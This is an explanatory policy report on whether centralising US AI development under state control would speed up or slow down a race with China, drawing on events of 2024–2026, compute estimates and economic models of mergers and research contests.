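# Centralising AI development under state control during a race: effects on timing and speed

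## What centralising AI development means, and where the race stands

Centralising AI development means merging a country's leading AI projects into one project that the state owns or directs. A government may consider this when it believes a rival state is close behind it in building advanced AI. In the United States, several private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the strongest systems. Each keeps its methods from the others and has its own supply of *compute*, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. A government that merged their work could pool all their compute and methods. It would also have to bring the companies' staff and machines under new management while the rival kept working, and the rival might respond by merging its own projects.

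Advocates of a merger often point to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. Most government action on AI so far has been much milder.

### Degrees of state involvement

Oversight is the mildest form. The state tests systems, inspects companies or sets rules, but the companies still decide what to build. In a typical case from May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates them before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Oversight can also be compulsory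 and still leave the research in the companies. A draft bill released the same week by two members of the House of Representatives would require developers of the most capable models to hire licensed outside auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Contracts give the state the influence of a customer. That influence grows if a company comes to depend on government orders, but the company can still refuse the terms and lose the sale.

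An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, and the terms determine how much control it gains. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends small stakes with capped or suspended voting rights, held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 goes much further and would take half the stock of the largest AI firms, with voting rights and board seats. Neither plan would by itself merge the firms' research programmes, which would remain rivals until the state ordered them to combine.

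Controlling compute gives a government more power over AI development, because nobody can train a leading model without a very large stock of advanced chips. India takes a mild approach, offering public compute to domestic developers. A harsher government could deny compute to every project except its own.

The most extreme form of state control is a single state-directed project, and only this counts as centralisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses the case where the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people in every cognitive domain, into one project under its direct control. Control of compute becomes centralisation only when it leaves one state-directed project and no others.

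Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchasing and the allocation of compute as the start of nationalisation, so on that account the nationalisation of AI has already begun. This is a reasonable description of where politics is heading, but it is less useful for working out the timing of a race. Buying shares does not move researchers or chips between laboratories, so it brings neither the faster work expected from a merger nor the disruption a merger causes.

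### Terms for describing a race

A country's *lead* is how much sooner it would reach a given capability than its rival. If country A's best laboratory will reach a capability in January and country B's will reach it in May, A has a four-month lead. The *finish* is the capability level that the racers treat as decisive, whether or not any level really is. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that planning only to reach the finish first is not enough, because a state also has to decide what to do with its advantage and how to handle threats from rivals as the finish gets close.

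People use "close race" to mean either that the rivals are nearly level (a *narrow gap*) or that little work remains before the finish (a *near finish*). Two countries could be a week apart with ten years of work ahead of them, or two years apart with the leader six months from the finish. In the first case, a government has to worry about its rival overtaking it during a merger. In the second, it has more room for setbacks but hardly any time for a merger's benefits to outweigh the disruption.

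Whether a merger saves time depends on two quantities. The *pooling speed-up* is the factor by which the merged project, once fully running, works faster than the leading separate project. The *reorganisation delay* is the period of slower progress while staff, compute, code and authority move into the merged project. Together they determine the *break-even point*, the amount of remaining work above which the merger saves time overall.

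As a hypothetical example, suppose that merging stops all progress for three months and that the merged project then works 1.25 times as fast as the best laboratory did alone. The break-even point is 15 months of remaining work at the old pace, because the merged project would need three months to reorganise and 12 to finish, the same total as the laboratory alone. The merger saves three months if 30 months of work remain (3 + 24 = 27), but loses nearly two if only six remain (3 + 4.8 = 7.8).

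*Preemption* is acting earlier than one otherwise would because a rival might act first. *Matching* is centralising or speeding up because a rival did. For example, a government preempts if it merges its AI companies two years earlier than planned because it fears a foreign government will merge its own first. The foreign government matches if it then merges its companies in response.

### The United States up to December 2026

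Between 2024 and the end of 2026, the US government built steadily closer ties with American AI companies and at times threatened them, but none of its measures merged their laboratories.

The plainest call for a merger came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and can only make recommendations. Its 2024 report, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI.

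Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy and various science agencies to adopt AI for government science. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met the energy secretary and the president's science adviser on 18 December 2025, at the first official meeting about the mission. The order does not call for combining the companies' own research.

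The government came closest to compulsion in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree. A senior official told The Washington Post that if Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve the Pentagon "regardless of if they want to or not" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*).

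The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president prioritise contracts and allocate materials for national defence. It also provides for loans and other incentives, and for voluntary agreements with industry, as AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains. The Act might let a president centralise AI development without a new law. As Hastings-Woodhouse sketches it, the government would compel companies to accept contracts for a national project, and would use its power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to claim the computing resources the project needs. The companies would keep their owners, but with so much compute reserved, nobody could train a leading model outside the project, and the result would look much like nationalisation.

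A literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but it might not work in practice, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts. Presidents have mostly used the law to speed up supplies, such as medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic, baby formula during the 2022 shortage, and food and bottled water for Puerto Rico after the 2017 hurricane. President Biden applied it to AI in 2023 as a form of oversight, requiring companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump repealed the order. Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had used the law to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies voiced similar doubts to the Post. Ordering several competitors to hand over chips, code and staff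 would go much further than overriding one company's terms of service, so a forced merger would have even less precedent than the threat against Anthropic did.

The government eventually cut Anthropic out of Pentagon work instead of absorbing the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude's presence in Pentagon systems was a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California set aside the Pentagon's designation under one statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from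 the federal government as a whole. The episode fits poorly with the idea that a racing state will bring every strong laboratory under its control. Hegseth had praised Anthropic's technology at the meeting where he delivered the threat, yet the Pentagon gave that technology up after a dispute over who controlled it.

Public ownership came onto the agenda on 5 June, when Trump told reporters that the government might take direct stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before then. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Reports in July put Altman's figure at 5 per cent of OpenAI, a modest holding in one company. In November, Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*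 (2026) still described that stake as something Altman had discussed proposing.

The administration has moved faster in buying stakes in companies. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted government stakes in roughly 20 companies in June and 41 by December. They include about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump has talked of adding Nvidia, whose chips train most leading models. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the administration had built this portfolio without congressional approval. So buying shares from a willing company is the easiest legal route into the industry. But it falls far short of a merger, because Intel and Nvidia are suppliers to the competing AI laboratories, and a minority stake in a supplier gives the state no authority over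 what a laboratory trains.

On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the term that Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

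Days later, on Sunday 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton summarised the administration's view of the race to The Wall Street Journal: "The risk of not being first is high." The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, and it has 120 days to write a report. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not function as an AI research laboratory. Its reported charter proposes studying an oversight question, whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force therefore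 bears only a slight likeness to the Manhattan Project, to which an opinion piece in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale compared it.

The 120 days, counted from the announcement, end around 1 February 2027, and no report had appeared by early December 2026. On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. These arrangements presuppose separate companies, each with its own board and models. The Justice Department has also set up a task force, which likewise has no research role. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super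 Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to coordinate AI-related prosecutions and civil cases and act as the department's contact with the Force.

### How far China has centralised

Public evidence suggests that China has not centralised AI development, even though it is a one-party state with an industrial policy for AI. This evidence is thinner than the evidence for the United States.

The Chinese state is most clearly involved in infrastructure. Kalash describes China as pursuing AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project. The models come from separate developers. Two of the best known, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release competing models under their own names. In June 2026 Transformer noted reports that DeepSeek was raising $7.4 billion in its first funding round, whereas a laboratory inside a state project would more likely draw on a state budget.

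Compute looks scattered as well. Transformer noted that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were reportedly seeking Nvidia's H200 chips through brokers and rented computing. If Beijing were allocating chips from a national pool, institutions like these would presumably be among the first to receive them. But the reports could equally reflect a shortage, so they are weak evidence that compute is scattered. In the same week, the US Commerce Department clarified that exports of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China need a licence. The guidance implies that Chinese firms run some of their computing abroad, or want to, and computing abroad would be harder for a merged national project to take over.

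Beijing has extended trade-secret protection to data and algorithms to prevent technology leaks. This helps keep methods inside the country, but it does not require DeepSeek to share them with Moonshot. A merger would add that sharing between laboratories.

On this evidence, China backs and steers its AI industry but has not merged the companies in it. A secret military programme could exist without appearing in this kind of reporting. The present arrangement also doesn't show what China would do if the United States merged its own companies. Beijing would face fewer obstacles from courts and legislators than Washington, and could probably order a merger more quickly.

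### How wide the gap is

In June 2026 Neo Research, an AI safety research group in Asia, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier in both general capabilities and cybersecurity risk, according to Transformer.

That estimate covers one model from one developer. If another Chinese laboratory had a stronger model at the time, the national gap was smaller than estimated. The estimate was also half a year old by December, and one strong release by either side can change a gap of a few months.

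A measured gap can also differ from a lead. Estimates of the gap usually measure how long ago American models had the score that the best Chinese model has now. The lead is the time China will need to reach today's American frontier, and the two numbers agree only if both sides keep improving at the same rate. If American progress is speeding up, Chinese developers whose best model matches the American frontier of three months ago could need much longer than three months to reach today's.

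Public tests also don't cover models that the laboratories have not released. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model internally about a month before the US government knew of it. Missing a month of progress is a large error when the measured gap is three months.

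## What merging AI projects gains and loses in speed

A merged American project would have roughly three to five times as much compute as the leading laboratory, according to published estimates. Its research would speed up by much less, because research speed rises more slowly than compute. Poor management and the loss of competing ideas could reduce the gain.

### Where the extra speed would come from

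Most of a laboratory's research compute goes into experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about 10 per cent went on the final training runs of models it released. It puts the share at about 12 per cent for Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that were never released. A merger would therefore mainly allow more experiments. With three times the chips, researchers could test three times as many ideas at once, or test the same ideas in runs closer to the size of the final model.

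Running tests near full size is useful because some improvements only show their value at that scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, published a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. That would favour a merged project. But the finding is disputable, because researchers first demonstrated the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in runs that were tiny by today's standards.

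A merged project could also do larger final training runs. The leading laboratories have held back from much larger runs partly because one would tie up their chips for months, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. Most of them would also have to link data centres in different places, which is less efficient than training at one site. Merging the companies would ease the chip shortage, but the data centres would still be far apart. Engineers would also have to adapt their code before a single run could use all the companies' chips, because Google designs its own, Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's, and OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's. Another reason for holding back, according to Transformer, is that researchers found cheaper ways to improve models after the main training run. If those methods keep working, being able to do a giant run will matter less.

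Each laboratory also has methods that the others lack, and a merged project could combine the best of them. The more the laboratories already know about each other, the less this adds. Denain and Wu list several ways ideas leak: publications, rumours, training on a competitor's outputs, studying how its models behave, and learning that something is possible. If the other laboratories are a few months behind the leader, the leader already has most of what they know. The benefit also comes only once, since after the merger there are no more domestic secrets to share.

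Competing laboratories repeat each other's failed experiments because they rarely publish them. Merging the laboratories would remove some of this duplication, but researchers within a large group also duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research in which doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

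### How speed grows with compute

A simple model of these diminishing returns treats research speed as proportional to compute raised to a power *a*. If a merger multiplies the leading project's compute by *m*, the project's speed rises by a factor of *m*^*a*. With *a* = 1, tripling compute would triple speed. With *a* = 0.5, a project needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to the leader. The leader's share of world compute would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, while the main Chinese project has 10 per cent. The leader would then have 2.5 times as much compute as before, so the pooling speed-up would be 2.5^0.4 = 1.44 if *a* is 0.4, and 2.5^0.6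 = 1.73 if *a* is 0.6.

These exponents are illustrative. Two recent papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), use the same relation with an exponent of 0.5, which would make the speed-up 1.58. In both papers, 0.5 is a calibration choice, not a measurement, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that value.

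The exponent is hard to measure because the leading companies increased all their research inputs at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of the returns to research effort come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress that seems to come from better ideas may have come from more chips.

It is also unclear whether compute or people are the scarcer input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When they measured compute by its raw amount, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that researchers and compute replace each other easily. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments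 it could run at close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

A merger brings in chips as well as researchers, but the merged project can still be short of compute for experiments if it also builds larger models. Suppose that large experiments are the bottleneck, and that the project triples both its research compute and the size of its largest model. Each near-full-size experiment then needs three times as much compute, so the project can run no more of them than before.

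Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no data on how each company split its compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year. Later OpenAI figures from Denain and Wu suggest that final training used much less compute than research did. The estimate based on large experiments depends heavily on that assumption, so it is weak evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

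### How large a national project could get

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP (arithmetic operations) by the end of 2027. The run would use about 10,000 times as much computation as the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would come about two years earlier than the existing trend implied.

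They assumed that the government would start the project, consolidate private compute in it and fund it as generously, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. They then estimated the available compute in two ways:

- *From a budget.* At its peak, Apollo took about 0.8 per cent of US GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year now. Three years of spending at that rate, with 80 per cent of the money going on hardware, would buy enough chips for a run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 100 days. This assumes that chips give 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year and that the run achieves 40 per cent of their peak speed.
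- *From chip sales.* Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to the United States gives a stock equivalent to 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. A 100-day run on that stock would reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders.

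Much of the two-year acceleration comes from extra money and power, which a government could provide without merging projects. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year. They also gave reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also cut the supply of chips. A huge purchase could drive up prices. Engineers also have to work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones, which takes time however many chips they have.

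Private spending has since overtaken the Apollo-sized budget in the estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud and internet companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. An Apollo-sized budget would be less than a third of the 2026 total, although some of that total pays for computing unrelated to leading AI models.

Berg and Ho's projection of 27 million chips for 2027 also looks low now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of world compute at that point, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 14 million H100 equivalents. Their holdings would pass the projection if they doubled, and world compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI alone expects to have data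 centres drawing at least ten gigawatts in 2027.

No company appears to have carried out a training run close in size to the one Berg and Ho described, which would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 400th as much. Larger runs may exist, because the leading companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the run Berg and Ho described would take about 13 such sites 100 days, or about six sites if lower-precision arithmetic doubled their output, as Berg and Ho assumed it would.

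A national project formed now would therefore gain little from an Apollo-sized budget. Its advantage over the leading laboratory would come mostly from merging existing projects, and would depend on how the country's compute is divided among them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, 0.62 million. Together these five American laboratories used about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The figures are uncertain, especially for DeepMind, which could have used anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

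The ratio could be higher if the state also took chips that the five laboratories don't use, since the laboratories together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. But many of the other chips run advertising systems, cloud services and other companies' models, so taking them would disrupt businesses far outside AI research.

Another way to find compute is to stop serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute by closing its products, but it would have lost the revenue that pays for the chips. It could have done this without a merger, so the extra speed should not count as a gain from pooling.

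### How long the gain lasts

If a merger makes research 1.58 times as fast, 24 months of work should take about 15 months. But this estimate assumes that the leading laboratory's compute would otherwise stay fixed, and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a laboratory reaches 2.5 times its present compute in about eight months without merging.

Such a merger can save at most those eight months, provided that compute grows at the same rate with or without it. The merged project starts with the compute that the laboratory would have had eight months later, and it keeps that head start. The exponent affects how quickly the saving approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. With an exponent of 0.5, and compute doubling every six months as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the merger saves 2.0 months if the laboratory would need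 six months to finish alone, 5.6 months if it would need 24, and 7.3 months if it would need 48. These figures exclude the reorganisation delay.

| Pooled compute, relative to the leading laboratory | Initial speed-up, *a* = 0.4 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.6 | Most time saved if compute quadruples yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times (plan in *AI 2027*) | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 8 months |
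| 3.5 times (five US laboratories, end of 2025) | 1.65 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 11 months |
| 4.5 times (middle of Berg and Ho's range) | 1.83 | 2.12 | 2.47 | 13 months |

The last row fits Berg and Ho's own estimate that consolidation would bring scaling forward by about a year.

A different model leads to the same conclusion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In the model, that length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves the rate of progress. The paper does not consider mergers, but a merger would raise the amount of compute once without changing its growth rate. The model therefore implies that progress would speed up for some months and then return to its old rate from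 a higher level.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute for experiments is what limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a period in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly without new chips. If such a period began soon after a merger, a head start of a few months could become a very large lead in capability.

If a merger delayed the purchase of new chips by eight months, it would cancel the whole gain in the first row of the table. Such a delay could plausibly happen, because companies buy chips with revenue and investors' money, while a state project might have to wait for a budget.

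Market competition is already concentrating some compute in the leading laboratories, which reduces how much a merger could add. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI reported that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If the two companies' compute keeps growing a third faster than the world total, their combined share will double in about two and a half years.

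### What a merger would slow down

Hadshar and Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the net effect of a merger on American speed was unclear. A merged project would have more compute, but they expected it to be more bureaucratic and thought that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. They also thought China might try to slow the project down. Their paper is a rough research note and does not put numbers on the gains or losses.

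Going faster now might let the United States go more slowly later, because a country with a longer lead has time to pause when its systems become dangerous. But if the government has justified the merger as a way to beat China, a pause may be politically harder to defend, even with a longer lead. The country might then speed up its research without using the time it gained.

Readers who discussed the note online emphasised management. One argued that two teams with identical compute can progress at very different rates, because speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run, how to debug a failed training run and what to write down. Competition among companies allows the best-run one to pull ahead, whereas a single project has only one management team, which will probably be worse than the best of five.

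The size of this loss depends on how much laboratories differ. Suppose five of them have the same compute, but differences in management make their speeds vary with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. If the speeds are normally distributed, the best of the five will on average be about 23 per cent faster than a typical one. A merged project with typical management would then lose much of its gain from pooling, and a speed-up of 1.44 would shrink to 1.17. The government could avoid this by putting the best laboratory in charge and giving it everyone else's chips, as in the *AI 2027* plan. But it would have to identify the best laboratory, and a team that runs one company well may struggle to manage three times as many people.

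One of the two authors tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow research down, but said a large enough increase in compute could change that view. The estimates for the end of 2025 put the increase at 3.5 times. With an exponent of 0.5, bad management would have to cut the project's speed by nearly half to cancel the gain from the extra compute. A slowdown that large seems unlikely in a project that keeps most of its researchers and lets them work as before, but possible in one that needs official approval for every large experiment.

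Secrecy rules could slow a merged project. In *AI 2027*, a contract with the Defense Department requires everyone who works on the leading company's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one, but the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety. The scenario describes the loss as "only somewhat costly", because by then AI systems do most of the work. A project that still depended on people would lose more. Military secrecy also tends to limit each team to the information it needs. If researchers from Google could not see OpenAI's results, the project would lose much of the sharing that was supposed to justify the merger.

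Without a domestic rival, the project would also have less reason to hurry. Hadshar and Davidson note that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and to more people. In AI, the revenue from these sales also pays for research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it used the added income to rent more compute. The state would need to replace this money if a merged project stopped selling its models, while a project that kept selling them as a monopoly would have less reason to improve them. Some rivalry would remain, since teams within a single project can still race each other and there would still be a foreign rival.

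A merged project might also stop pursuing some ideas. In the online discussion, one reader gave the example of nuclear fusion, saying that many groups were making quick progress in the 1960s until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the public money and spent it on ever larger versions. Another reader replied that fusion had needed better magnets and materials than existed at the time, and that the field probably centralised because the problem was hard. The exchange does not settle why progress slowed, but it shows how a central budget can end work on other designs before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded.

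### Why luck matters

The arithmetic so far assumes that progress is predictable, so the laboratory with the most compute always finishes first. Under that assumption, the country's second-best laboratory adds nothing to the country's chances of winning, and its chips would be more useful to the leading laboratory. But if success depends partly on luck, the second laboratory might finish first, and a merger removes that chance.

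Suppose two allied laboratories and one foreign rival are looking for a single decisive breakthrough. Each has the same chance of finding it in any given month, however long it has searched, so each is equally likely to be first. The allies together have a 2/3 chance of winning.

If the allies merge, their laboratory has twice the rival's resources. If a laboratory's monthly success rate is proportional to its resources raised to the power *b*, the merged laboratory's rate is 2^*b* times the rival's, and its chance of winning is 2^*b*/(2^*b* + 1). This chance is 0.59 for *b* = 0.5, 0.67 for *b* = 1 and 0.74 for *b* = 1.5. In this race, merging raises the allies' chance only if returns to scale are increasing (*b* > 1), meaning that doubling the resources more than doubles the success rate.

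Diminishing returns do more harm when more laboratories merge. Five allied laboratories racing one equal rival have a 5/6 chance of winning, or 83 per cent. If all five merge and *b* is 0.5, their chance falls to 69 per cent.

Merging could bring increasing returns if the breakthrough required a training run that neither ally could afford alone. Epoch AI notes that a few changes that have more effect in larger training runs may account for much of the measured improvement in algorithms. If the next important change is one of these, two medium-sized laboratories might both miss it. Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, the market can support two projects, and competition between them might produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost.

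The condition about increasing returns holds only if there is a single breakthrough. Suppose instead that a laboratory has to make several advances in sequence, and that separate laboratories keep their advances secret, so each has to make all of them itself. Two separate allies still have a 2/3 chance of winning, because all three laboratories are equal. The merged laboratory's chance rises with the number of advances needed, because luck tends to even out and its higher average speed matters more. With *b* = 0.5, its chance is 0.59 for one advance, 0.66 for three, 0.68 for four and 0.78 for ten, so merging improves the allies' odds when four or more advances are needed, even with strongly diminishing returns.

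Much of the disagreement about mergers is about which of these races is more realistic. If AI advances through many small improvements to data, code and training methods, the race has many steps and pooling helps. If the finish depends on one unexpected idea, separate laboratories are more useful, though less so if they all try the same thing. Merging two laboratories loses nothing if they follow the same approach and always succeed or fail together.

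These examples assume that a merger leaves effort unchanged, but it might not. Huck, Konrad and Müller, in *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (2002), studied lottery-like contests, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If two of three equal contestants merge and become no more efficient, two equal contestants remain, and the merged pair's combined chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

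The chance falls because the merged contestant spends less. If the prize is worth 90 and there are three separate contestants, each does best by spending 20, so the two allies spend 40 between them. After the merger, the allies no longer compete with each other and cut their combined spending to 22.5, while the rival raises its own from 20 to 22.5. The merger raises the allies' expected gain after costs from 20 to 22.5, but it works against a government that merged its companies in order to win the race.

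The merged project could prevent this by continuing to spend 40. The rival then does best by spending 20, and the allies' chance returns to 2/3. The loss in the lottery contest therefore comes from the lack of a domestic rival, not from waste in the merged project. A state that expects a merger to save money may end up with a lower chance of winning than before.

The economist Richard Nelson made the classic case for pursuing several designs at once in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). At the start of a difficult project, engineers often cannot tell which design will turn out best. If early work is cheap and quickly shows which designs are promising, it makes sense to begin several, compare the results and then spend heavily on the best one. For example, if the quality of each design is an independent draw from a normal distribution,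 the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so beyond some point the money is better spent on developing the design that already looks best.

AI research partly meets Nelson's conditions, because a small experiment costs far less than a full training run. But if some methods work only at large scale, small experiments give misleading results, and comparing methods requires expensive large runs.

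Nelson's argument doesn't require the attempts to take place in separate companies. A single project could give five teams their own chips and let each follow its own approach. But its director would always be tempted to take chips from the teams that looked weaker, whereas separate companies can pursue an unpopular idea for as long as they can pay for it.

Hadshar and Davidson mention a design that would merge only part of the work. A central project would carry out pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and safety tests. It would then give several private companies access to models close to its best, which they would adapt and sell. This would pool compute for the largest runs and keep some competition in the later stages. But the country would have only one approach to pre-training, and a mistake there would delay every company that relied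 on the models.

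## How much time reorganising research costs

No government has forced its leading AI companies into a single project, so nobody has measured how much research time would be lost in such a merger. The closest evidence comes from reorganisations inside AI companies, studies of scientists whose employers were acquired, and mergers and splits of government departments.

A reorganisation delay has a length, which is the number of months the merged project works more slowly than the leading laboratory would have done alone, and a depth, which is how much more slowly it works. Stopping completely for three months and working 25 per cent slower for a year both lose three months of progress, but the slow year delays completion more because the speed-up from pooling starts nine months later. If a delay has length *L* and depth *d* (as a fraction), and the merged project then works *s* times as fast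 as the leading laboratory did, the break-even point is *L* × (1 + *d*/(*s* − 1)) months of remaining work at the leading laboratory's pace. With a speed-up of 1.25, that is 15 months for the three-month stop and 24 months for the slow year.

### Which parts of a merger stop research

Researchers can keep working as before during much of a merger, including while lawyers draft the orders. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but owners can dispute the price after the transfer. Courts are slow, and the dispute over Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work took almost seven months to reach an appeals court ruling. But a lawsuit takes up little research time unless a judge suspends the merger after some of the staff and chips have moved.

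A merger could do damage before it starts if companies expect it. A company that thinks the state will take its data centres has less reason to order chips, and its investors have less reason to pay for them.

Engineers can copy data and rewrite code in the background. Nobody has to move the chips either, since each data centre can keep running its existing software under new management. But before the project can use all the data centres for one training run, engineers have to adapt the code to each make of chip and check that a model trains correctly on it. Until they finish, the project has separate pools of compute, which are good for experiments but not for a giant run. This work also takes up engineers who would otherwise be making the next model train faster.

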